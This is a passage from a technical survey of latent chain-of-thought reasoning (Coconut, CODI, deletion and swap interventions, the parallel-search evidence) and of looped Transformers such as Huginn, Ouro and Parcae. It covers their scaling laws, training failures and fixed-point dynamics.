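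### Several candidates in one vector

The evidence for parallel search comes from ProsQA, the puzzles about invented categories. Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after one or more thoughts, made it continue in text starting with "Every", and measured the probability it gave each category name of coming next. After one thought, the model divided its probability among several categories one rule away from the starting point. After two thoughts, it gave more probability to categories two rules away that led to the right answer. They read this as breadth-first search, which spreads outward one step at a time.

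*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network could do this. Each category has its own vector, nearly perpendicular to the others, so the network can add several together and still tell which ones the sum contains. Suppose the rules lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. In the first layer, the position of each rule collects the two categories that the rule connects. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every rule whose first category it contains and adds the second category of each. One thought turns A into A + B + C, and the next turns that into A + B + C + D + E. If the puzzle offers D and Q as answers, the network picks D because the sum contains it.

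If the shortest route between any two categories has at most *D* steps, a two-layer network of this kind needs only *D* thoughts. The best known method with written steps and a fixed number of layers needs on the order of *n*² tokens for *n* categories, though nobody has proved that it can't be done with fewer. Like flood fill, the construction marks everything it can reach and rejects nothing, so it is a built-in algorithm but not an internal search in the narrower sense.

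The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but Coconut's training might not find them. Zhu and colleagues also found that a trained model's thoughts resemble the sums their construction predicts, but the resemblance doesn't show that the model's answers depend on it.

### Errors that accumulate

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, assume superposition and use it to explain why Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA but lost to it on GSM8K. They attribute the difference to how strongly a model commits to one path, which they measure by the probability of the most likely next token and call the *Symbolic Index*. A model that writes its steps has an index near 1, so it follows one path exactly and neglects the others, while a latent chain has a low index, so it keeps several paths open but calculates imprecisely.

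The argument about calculation is the sturdier half. It starts from the advantage that Nye and colleagues saw in text, that each token rounds off small errors. Latent thoughts pass them on. If every step adds random noise with a total variance of *d*σ² and can magnify existing errors by a factor of up to *L*, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

(1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²) · *d*σ².

This is a worst case, because *L* only limits how much a step can magnify an error. With *d*σ² = 1 and six thoughts, the formula gives 1.3 for *L* = 0.5, 6 as *L* approaches 1, and 103 for *L* = 1.5. The total error therefore stays small if each step shrinks errors but grows rapidly if each step magnifies them, and the theorem doesn't establish which case describes Coconut. It also treats each thought as a function of the previous one alone, whereas a real model attends to the question on every pass, which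 may correct some errors. CODI nearly matched the accuracy of written steps on GSM8K with GPT-2, so noise can't be a decisive obstacle over six thoughts.

The argument about exploration is weaker. Zou and colleagues compare the model's next-step probabilities with an even spread over all valid next steps. They assume that a written chain puts nearly all its probability on one option, so its distance from the even spread grows without limit as the chain becomes more certain. They prove that Coconut's distance stays finite. The comparison is with a single written chain, and they acknowledge that a model can also explore by writing several. The bigger problem is that latent thoughts hardly contribute to the ProsQA result the theory is meant to explain, as Hao and colleagues' own control without thoughts had shown.

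Zou and colleagues also present a proof that latent thoughts need staged training. CODI's training has no stages, and it does better than Coconut on GSM8K, so the result can't hold for every training objective.

### Dots that do useful work

The placeholder explanation goes back to *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small Transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. Models that first processed a row of meaningless dots did much better than models that had to answer immediately. Each dot gives the network another position, and different positions can check different combinations of entries at the same time before the last position collects the results.

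Like LaMDA's dots, these add no serial depth, so they help only with problems that split into independent parts. Models also have difficulty learning to use them. The models in these experiments needed training that included written solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

If Coconut's continuous thoughts were only placeholders, like filler dots, fixed tokens should work just as well. Hao and colleagues found that fixed tokens did match them on ProsQA, a logic benchmark, but not on GSM8K, a math benchmark. The placeholder explanation was therefore likely to be right for logic puzzles but unlikely to be right for math.

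### The search pattern without the vectors

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the ProsQA measurement on several versions of GPT-2. One version went through Coconut's training stages with a fixed, learned token in each thought position, so no thought could pass a result to the next. It showed the same pattern as Coconut, with probability moving towards the categories that lead to the answer. Another version fed its hidden states back as Coconut does, but 30% of the time it trained on examples from other stages. Its pattern was reversed, strong at first and weaker with more thoughts. The pattern seems to depend on the training schedule rather than on feeding vectors back.

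It didn't look much like a search either. Most of the probability was on categories that lead to the right answer, whereas a model that holds several candidates should also give some probability to categories that don't.

As with probes, reading a pattern from the thoughts doesn't show that the model uses it. Coconut has processed the whole question before its first thought, and every later position can attend to whatever the network worked out there. A readout from the thoughts may then look like progress even if the thoughts don't contribute to the answer. An intervention changes the thoughts but not the question, so any change in the answer must come through the thoughts.

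The intermediate results that researchers have read out of CODI's thoughts on GSM8K are also weak evidence that the continuous vectors carry the reasoning. In Aswal and colleagues' tests, the version with fixed tokens produced correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI did. In every model, the numbers soon stopped matching the order of the written steps.

Aswal and colleagues then deleted the thoughts from the trained models:

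| GPT-2 version | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts deleted | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut's stages, fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Written steps | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

On ProsQA, Coconut does about as well without its thoughts, even when the extra positions are removed too. On GSM8K, its accuracy falls 28 points without them, to 7.7%. Some of that loss probably comes from an input format the model never trained on, because 7.7% is less than half of what Hao and colleagues' model scored when it trained on answers alone. The model with mixed stages scored higher without its thoughts, perhaps because it had kept training on solutions with more written steps and went back to writing them.

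Deleting the thoughts can't show what they do when they are present, so Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a second question with a different answer, replacing the hidden states at selected positions with those from the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the original thoughts did nothing to recover the original answer, but restoring the hidden states at the question's positions did recover it. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI, even though the question still belonged to the other problem. The GSM8K result is hard to explain if the thoughts are only placeholders, because the vectors must have carried something specific to the original problem.

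They argue that even on ProsQA, the thoughts' influence on the answer is a matter of degree. Within each thought, they found the directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive. Removing these directions changed almost nothing, but magnifying them by factors of up to 100 changed Coconut's answers more often than magnifying random directions did. Because the effect appears only under magnification, it is weak evidence that the model uses these directions at their normal size.

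### Puzzles with one changed rule

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested whether the models follow the rules of a ProsQA puzzle. In 405 puzzles, they changed one connection so that the correct answer switched to the other of the two offered categories. A model that traces the rules should switch its answer too. Of the puzzles each model had originally solved, the model with written steps switched its answer on 72.5%, Coconut on 16.6%, CODI on 3.8%, and a model trained on answers alone on 0.3%. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the unchanged puzzles.

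In a control late in training, accuracy was 96.8% after edits that kept the correct answer the same and 20.9% after edits that changed it, so the edits did not simply confuse the models. A model that keeps its old answer when the rules no longer support it has learned a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the puzzle the shortcut depends on.

This result weakens the case for parallel search more than the deletion result does. A model could do just as well with its thoughts deleted because it runs an effective search in the layers that process the question, but such a search would have found the new route.

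### What the vectors hold in arithmetic

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of latent thoughts that carry results. Liang and Pan trained three-layer CODI models on chains of updates. The state starts as the first input. For each further input, the model multiplies the state by that input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 6, the state goes from 7 to 14 (7 × 9 + 1 = 64) and then to 35 (14 × 6 + 1 = 85).

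For chains of three inputs, the intermediate result, here the 14, could be read out from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. This result also affected the answer. Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the hidden state from the original run at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent phase could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80% and at the second up to about 70%, but the later thoughts recovered nothing, so most of the six were superfluous. The model read the last input directly from the question just before answering and combined it with the stored result at that point.

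With four inputs, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. With five or more, only the last one or two did, and giving the model up to 20 thoughts did not make the earlier ones appear. Liang and Pan suggest that the model can skip them because multiplication modulo 50 discards information about earlier states. For example, if the next input is 10, the states 14 and 19 both become 41, since 140 and 190 leave the same remainder. An input preserves all the information in the state only if it shares no factor with 50, which is true of 20 of the 49 possible inputs. In a long chain, an average of 0.7 updates follow the last one that loses information.

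With a prime modulus such as 41, no update loses anything, and the answer depends on the entire chain. CODI then mostly failed, and no intermediate results showed up in its thoughts. The table gives accuracy across chains of different lengths:

| Modulus | 41 (prime) | 46 | 48 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| CODI | 9% | 17% | 91% | 44% |
| Answers only | 5% | 6% | 46% | 26% |

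The theory doesn't explain why CODI did little better at 46, which is not prime, than at 41. Still, CODI can't do the calculation on chains that allow no compression, while the model with written steps can.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested individual thoughts in Coconut and CODI models of up to four billion parameters by setting one of the six thoughts to zero and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the figure mostly stayed below 10%. Zeroing a middle thought often had the largest effect. These tests may understate the role of the thoughts if the other five hold some of the same information as the deleted one.

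They also measured which later thoughts each change affected. In models that write out their steps, at least 60% of the influence went to the next step. Latent thoughts had much more influence on distant thoughts, and in Coconut early thoughts often acted directly on the last one. So even where latent thoughts matter, they don't form a step-by-step chain like a written solution.

To look for competing candidates, Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and kept those that a model answered both ways when sampled repeatedly. They scored each thought by the smaller of its probabilities for yes and no, which is high only while both answers are still open. When they took the probabilities from the model's own predictions for the answer, the score was low at every thought, as if the model had decided early. When they used a separate readout of the hidden states, the score was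 much higher and fell only at the last thought. The two measurements conflict on when the model decides, and neither directly tests for parallel search, because a model can be undecided between yes and no without following several lines of reasoning.

### Knowledge questions, chess and images

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran the swap test on larger models. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters to use either five latent thoughts or written steps, then swapped these between questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Swapping the written steps lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Swapping the latent thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers but never lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 points.

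They concluded that the latent thoughts are placeholders. The evidence is good for this setting but doesn't extend far beyond it. The models learned to use latent thoughts on ProntoQA, where models do almost as well without them, and many MMLU questions require recall rather than calculation. The comparison with written steps also exaggerates the difference, because a written solution often contains its conclusion. A model given another question's solution may simply copy the wrong answer.

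*The Weight of Silence* brings the same kind of test to chess. The study trained Qwen3, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 12,002 positions with written explanations in five sections, and then replaced the first two sections, on king safety and checks, with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that required a legal move before it counted quality. The table shows how often the model made legal moves in 100 test positions:

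| Content of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector for all positions | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions deleted) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The content of the thoughts made no difference at either stage. Deleting the positions caused a small loss, which a repeat with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning confirmed. Performance collapsed only when zeros replaced the thoughts. The model never receives an all-zero vector in normal use, so the collapse shows that it can't handle an unfamiliar input, not that it uses its thoughts. Similarly, in Jin and colleagues' final Llama version of CODI, zeros changed 37% of the answers on ProsQA, but noise changed only 1.4%. Li and colleagues also relied mainly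 on zeros. They compared six kinds of replacement on one model and found that the same thoughts mattered most under each, though milder replacements changed fewer answers.

The researcher attributes the improvement in legal moves to the weights rather than to a scratchpad. The results fit that explanation, but latent reasoning had little to do in this model. The model still wrote out the sections on captures, threats and improvements before choosing a move. It also matched Stockfish's best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about the rate the study expects from random legal moves. When a third section was no longer written out, the share of legal moves fell to 19% and the staged training stopped.

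Models that reason about images behave the same way. Their latent thoughts stand for an intermediate picture, such as an enlarged detail. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, replaced the latent thoughts of four such models with noise, zeros or vectors from unrelated pictures, or skipped them. On both main benchmarks, each model stayed within two points of its normal accuracy under at least one such replacement.

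They then tested whether better thoughts would help by supplying vectors computed from the correct intermediate picture, but the results hardly improved. This is probably because an enlarged detail contains nothing that the original picture lacks, so the model doesn't learn to use it. One of the models, LanteRn, did learn to depend on the vectors when the researchers hid the relevant part of the picture during training and testing. It scored 75% with the correct vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones.

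A model may depend on its latent thoughts and still fail because they are poor. On puzzles about rotated shapes, a model trained to use the rotated picture scored 86% when given the correct vectors but only 33% with the vectors it generated itself, which were nearly the same for every puzzle. Random guessing gives 25%. Another model may ignore its thoughts because it doesn't need them, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

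### Answer format, model size and training stage

These studies agree that the content of the thoughts has little effect on logic puzzles, knowledge questions and most of the visual tasks, but matters when a model has to calculate an open-ended answer. Jin and colleagues compared open-ended answers with choices on the same GSM8K problems. One Coconut model had to give the number, while another chose between the right number and a wrong one. As training went on, replacing the thoughts with noise changed more of the open-ended answers but fewer of the choices.

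Coconut beat written reasoning on the two-choice problems and lost to it on the open-ended ones. It also beats written reasoning on ProsQA, which offers two choices as well. Its advantage has thus appeared where its continuous thoughts matter least. The answer format may not be the only cause, because the two GSM8K models were trained separately and the wrong options may contain clues to the right answer.

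Larger models seem to depend less on any single thought. In Li and colleagues' tests, answers changed less often as the models grew from GPT-2 to a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. A larger model can compute more while it reads the question, which may make the thoughts less necessary. But these studies did not test open-ended math on models with more than four billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested larger models only on multiple-choice questions and prompts unrelated to math.

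Coconut's response to changed rules also depends on the stage of training, which Jin and colleagues tracked by saving the model after every epoch. Between epochs 11 and 20, GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of solved puzzles in which changing a rule changed its answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When the third step became latent, the fall was steepest for three-step puzzles, which lost their last written step. Holding the model at the previous stage for six more epochs delayed the drop by six epochs. A one-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same decline. CODI, which uses all six thoughts from the start, hardly followed the changed rules at any point.

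So Coconut followed the rules while it still wrote part of the solution, and it acquired the shortcut as the written steps disappeared. Jin and colleagues tried to prevent this by training each thought to predict the first token of the category that the deleted step had reached. With this training, the final model switched its answer in 30% of cases instead of 10% and was more accurate. Models that wrote out their steps still followed the changed rules far more often.

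## Running the same layers several times

Looped layers add depth within a single pass, whereas latent thoughts add passes. The loops reuse the same weights, so the network gets deeper without gaining parameters.

### From the Universal Transformer to Huginn

The idea reached the Transformer a year after its invention, when Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the stack of different layers with a single layer that runs *T* times. If *H* stands for the hidden states at all positions, one step, as *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) writes it out, is

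*H*′ = Norm(*H* + Attention(*H*)),

new *H* = Norm(*H*′ + F(*H*′)),

where Norm rescales each vector to a standard size and F is the feed-forward step. At each step, the network also adds a signal that marks the position in the text and the number of the step. Nothing in the weights fixes *T*, so the same network can run for 6 steps or 60. The original version also learned how many steps to spend on each input, but later versions often left this out, as *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts.

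Recent looped models usually keep some ordinary layers at both ends. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, did this in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They reasoned that the first and last layers of a language model do distinctive work, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable. For a text *x* and *r* loops, Huginn computes

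*e* = Opening(*x*),

*s*ᵢ = Block(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*,

next-token probabilities = Closing(*s*ᵣ).

The starting state *s*₀ is random noise, which encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it starts. The block also receives the processed input *e* on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to minimising a function by small downhill steps, where each step depends on the problem's data as well as the current guess.

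Huginn has 2 opening layers, a block of 4 layers that it runs *r* times, and 2 closing layers, so a pass runs through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers. One loop gives 8 layers and 32 loops give 132, using the same 8 layers of weights. The block holds about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion, so at 32 loops Huginn does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters.

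### Training with a random number of loops

Huginn was trained to predict the next token on about 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and mathematics. Unlike the latent-thought methods, it did not need written solutions for training.

Each training step used a random number of loops, 32 on average. Most draws were somewhat lower and a few were much higher, so the model could not depend on a fixed number of loops. Computing a gradient means working backwards through the loops, which normally requires storing the results of each one. Geiping and colleagues went back through only the last 8, so memory use stayed the same however many loops ran. The opening layers still received a gradient from each of those 8 loops, because *e* enters all of them.

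The table shows accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing gives 25%. ARC consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, and SciQ tests science knowledge.

| Loops | Layers run | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 47.1% |
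| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 36.1% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 48.7% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 65.2% | 93.5% |

Accuracy on SciQ and ARC-Easy had nearly levelled off by 8 loops, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag kept improving. Geiping and colleagues write that accuracy on HellaSwag is close to its peak after only 8 loops, which doesn't fit these figures. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 34.8% with 32. The prompt contained eight worked solutions, so the loops improved written reasoning rather than replacing it.

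Part of this rise comes from how the model was trained. Training rarely used 8 loops or fewer, so the scores in the upper rows are low because the model ran for fewer loops than it usually did in training. These scores don't show that each additional loop performs another step of reasoning. Showing that requires measuring the model's internal states.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a second model with the same layers and data but only one run through the block. After 180 billion tokens, this single-pass model scored 1.8% on GSM8K and 27.0% on ARC-Challenge, while Huginn scored 9.0% and 29.2%. The two models had the same number of parameters, but the single-pass model took perhaps a ninth of the computation to train, because training Huginn took about as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison shows that loops make a small set of weights more useful,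 but not whether the extra computation would have helped more in a larger model.

### Using knowledge and storing it

Huginn did poorly on questions that require remembered facts. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 38.2%, against 46.2% for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the prompt included a relevant fact, the scores rose to 49.2% and 53.4%, roughly halving the gap. Geiping and colleagues conclude that their model can reason about its context but has memorised fewer facts. But the loops may not explain Huginn's improvement, since Pythia-12B, an older model without loops, gained more from the added fact.

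*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run the whole stack of layers four times. They trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn, and match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks. Based on controlled experiments, the researchers also attribute the advantage to better manipulation of knowledge, not a greater capacity to store it.

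One would expect this from the design, because a loop adds the sequential steps needed to combine facts but no weights to store more of them. An ordinary model can fail a question that requires two facts because it finds the first only after the layers that could retrieve the second. In Ouro, those layers run again with the first fact already in the hidden state.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

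Looping adds depth without adding parameters, and looped models can be trained without written solutions. Geiping and colleagues also hope that a network with few weights and a lot of computation will learn general procedures because it has little room to memorise. Having fewer weights helps on a phone, where memory is scarce. But each loop takes as much computation as running the same number of new layers, and a developer could use that computation for a larger ordinary model or more data.

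In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that had the same training budget. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, so they suggest a baseline of about 10.4 billion parameters, which makes its match with a 12-billion-parameter model much less surprising. For Huginn, they suggest a baseline of 112 billion, 32 times its size. That is too high, because more than half of Huginn's parameters lie outside the loop and training skips the backward pass for most loops. Geiping and colleagues' own estimate of 32 billion is more plausible.

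On that estimate, Huginn used about 1.5 times as much training computation as OLMo-7B, which was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The two score about the same on most standard benchmarks. Huginn scores much higher in math, but its training data was also weighted heavily towards math and code. Comparisons between separately built models can't settle the matter, and several groups have since run controlled comparisons.

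### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared models that all run 20 layers per token. Two opening and two closing layers run once. The 16 layers in between are either all different, or a block of 8 that runs twice, a block of 4 that runs four times, or a block of 2 that runs eight times. All four designs need almost the same computation, but the looped ones have fewer weights. The researchers trained 116 models at six compute budgets and fitted the formula

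loss = *E* + *A* · (*N*₁ + *r*^φ · *N*₂)^(−α) + *B* · *D*^(−β).

Here *N*₁ is the number of parameters that run once, *N*₂ the number in the loop and *D* the number of training tokens. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much the extra runs of the loop help. If φ were 1, a block that runs four times would be as good as four different blocks, while if φ were 0, the extra runs would not help at all.

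The fit gave φ = 0.46, so running a block four times helps about as much as having 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks. Suppose a looped model has 410 million parameters, about 200 million of them in a block that runs four times. Those 200 million are equivalent to about 380 million ordinary parameters, so the model does as well as an ordinary one with 580 million. Training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters.

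At equal compute, the four-loop models had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary ones. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so the looped models typically gave that token 5% to 8% less probability. In a check with about twenty times the largest budget, the gap was 0.06. The gap was wider with eight loops.

These figures are for predicting ordinary text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. On math word problems and basic reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference at the budgets they tested, and they call the relationship to reasoning unresolved. Saunshi and colleagues had earlier found that looped models do about as well as ordinary ones of equal depth on reasoning tasks but much worse on memorisation.

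Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, published by Meta on 30 September, found the same division at a larger scale. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the feed-forward step comes in several versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. The *active* parameters are those that a single token passes through. The study's formula for the value of a loop, in the case without experts, is

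effective parameters = *N* + κ₁ · *N*₂ · (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/κ₂)),

where *N* is the actual number of parameters, *N*₂ again the number in the loop, and κ₁ and κ₂ are fitted constants. With more loops, the gain approaches κ₁ · *N*₂ and never exceeds it, whereas *r*^0.46 grows without limit. After fitting both forms to models with up to 8 loops, the researchers predicted the loss of models with 16. The bounded form had an error of 0.009 and the power of *r* an error of 0.031. Having more experts raised the ceiling, probably because the router can send a token to different experts on different loops, so that a repeated layer is no longer quite the same layer.

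They then trained a looped model with 0.3 billion active parameters on about 3 trillion tokens and an ordinary one twice its size on about 6 trillion, at roughly the same training cost:

| | Ordinary, 0.6 billion active | Looped, 0.3 billion active, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.9% | 42.2% |
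| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 39.8% | 27.1% |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| Computation per token at answer time | 1 | 1.5 |

The looped model matched the ordinary one on reasoning with half the weights, but did much worse on facts, probably in part because it had seen half as many tokens. It needed 50% more computation per answer to reach its reasoning scores. The fitted formula similarly predicts that, for one fixed training budget, the best model has two loops if its weights must fit into 3 gigabytes and no repetition if they can take up 10 gigabytes.

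### Why looped models are hard to train

Looped layers can also fail in ways that a stack of different layers rarely does. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train Huginn. In the first, each loop made the hidden states at different positions more alike, until the model predicted the same state for every token. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops gave the same result as one. The third attempt, with more normalisation inside the block and a lower learning rate, worked.

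Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced another kind of failure to the way the block combines the old state with the input. They write a loop as

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A* · *h*ₜ + *B* · *e* + (the result of the attention and feed-forward steps),

where *A* and *B* are matrices. If *A* lengthens some direction of the state by 10% on each loop, that part of the state is 21 times as long after 32 loops. The researchers found that runs in which *A* came to stretch the state in this way were the ones that blew up. Their fix forces *A* to shrink every component of the state slightly, whatever training does to the weights. The previous design stayed stable only at the lowest of five learning rates, or the two lowest with extra normalisation. Parcae was stable at all five.

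Once its training was stable, Parcae beat ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data. On CORE, a combined score over many benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 28.4, compared with 25.5 for the Transformer. The 770-million-parameter version came close to the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer. But Parcae loops the middle third of its layers, and running them eight times more than triples the computation per token. The 770-million-parameter model therefore does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2.6 billion parameters, twice the size of the one it nearly matched.

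Prairie and colleagues also tested whether a model of fixed size gains more from extra loops or extra training data when the training compute is fixed. For a 140-million-parameter model, the best number of loops rose from 2 at the smallest compute budget to 10 at one 64 times as large. At that largest budget, looping gave a CORE score of 16.2, compared with 15.0 for more data without loops. Small models eventually stop benefiting from more text, and extra loops then become the better use of compute. The comparison did not include using the compute to train a larger model.

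Shortcuts that save computation during training can also distort these results. Like Huginn, Parcae computes gradients through only some of its loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this shortcut lowers the loss, because the saved computation can be used to train on more data. But φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so each loop helped less, probably because the early loops no longer get a good training signal. Another change, which carries two parallel streams of information between loops, raised φ to 0.65. With that change, a model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets, though the ordinary model had not received the same improvement.

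### Looped models that win at equal cost

Gao and colleagues claim that their looped models clearly outperform ordinary ones. Their largest, Loopie-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion active parameters. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next, whereas Ouro runs the entire stack before repeating it. They compared Loopie-20B with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on the same data for the same amount of time. Loopie-20B was behind at first, drew ahead after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. The same pattern held at four smaller sizes.

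The two models had equal training time, but Loopie does about 1.42 times as much computation per token, by Gao and colleagues' count. It stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches that keep the graphics processors busier. This saves money for a developer who pays by the hour, but the saving depends on the hardware and software. The comparison also doesn't show that a loop is as useful as a new layer, and Loopie uses only two loops because the benefit of each further one fell off quickly. The eight benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests that mostly cover knowledge and common sense. Looping usually helps least on these, so the win may understate what Loopie gains on harder reasoning.

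In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) separated looping from the other changes that usually come with it. Looped models normalise the state between loops and add the processed input back, but an ordinary model can do both too. They tuned each design separately, because settings that suit an ordinary Transformer can hide another design's benefit. They then compared the designs by how many times more compute a standard Transformer would need to reach the same loss.

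At their largest budget, the answer was 1.25 for an ordinary model with only the normalising and adding back, and 1.34 for a model that also ran a second, separate copy of its middle layers. Looping the model by sharing weights between the two copies lowers the figure by about 6%, to about 1.26. Almost all of the looped model's advantage therefore came from the normalising and adding back, which an ordinary model can also use. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since a looped model can beat a plain Transformer but only tie with a Transformer that has the same improvements.

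Two other results favour loops more clearly. When a model began training with two loops and switched to four partway through, the figure rose to 1.36 with no additional weights, though growing the model with separate copies of the layers did better, at 1.55. Loops also helped when data was scarce. With 100 million tokens of text, repeated ten times, the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops then took 2.2 times less compute than enlarging the model to reach the same loss. Larger models overfit the repeated text, and overfitting seems to depend on how many parameters a model stores rather than on how often it uses them.

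### Adding loops to a finished model

Developers already have many good models without loops, and training looped versions from scratch is expensive. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) instead turn a trained model into a looped one by making its middle layers repeat and then continuing to train it. The original training supplies the stored knowledge, which loops do little to increase.

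Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, repeated a block of layers in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. With one loop, the modified model behaves like the original. On later loops, a small trainable connection adds the output of the opening layers back in. Shapiro compared training the whole repeated block, 180 million parameters, with training an add-on of 6 million parameters while the original weights stayed frozen. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 84.0% and 83.8% respectively. The add-on version was more accurate on problems of up to 11 steps and less accurate on longer ones.

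Shapiro first trained the model with the correct intermediate result for each step, and it learned to carry out one step of the task per loop. It kept doing this after training switched to grading only the final answer, which suggests that the model had learned a procedure and not just a mapping to the answer. The early supervision served the same purpose as written steps that are gradually removed in an ordinary model.

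## What happens inside the model from loop to loop

Shapiro's retrofitted model learned to carry out one step of its task per loop, but only after training on the correct result of every step. Huginn, Parcae and Ouro learned from ordinary text, and nothing in that training specified what each loop should do. To find out what each loop does, researchers track the hidden state from loop to loop or read out the answer the model would give if it stopped early.

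### Fixed points and cycles

A *fixed point* is a state that a further loop leaves unchanged. Suppose the state is a single number *x* and each loop replaces it with 0.5*x* + 1. The fixed point is 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Starting from 10, the loops give 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. Starting from 0, they give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and also approach 2. Every loop halves the distance to 2, so the starting point soon makes little difference. A rule that shrinks all distances like this is called a *contraction*.

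*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) points out that a fixed point can exist without the loops reaching it. The rule 1.5*x* − 1 also leaves 2 unchanged, but a state that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.15, then 2.225, and keeps moving away from 2.

The added 1 represents the question, which Huginn's block receives again on every loop. If 3 were added instead, the state would settle at 6. With nothing added, 0.5*x* shrinks toward 0 from any start, so a question present only in the starting state would be lost.

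A block usually has several layers, and each can have its own fixed point. Suppose the state is a single number, the first layer halves it and the second adds 1. Once the loop has settled, the state is always 1 after the first layer and 2 after the second. The state still changes within each loop, but it follows the same path every time, called a *cyclic trajectory*.

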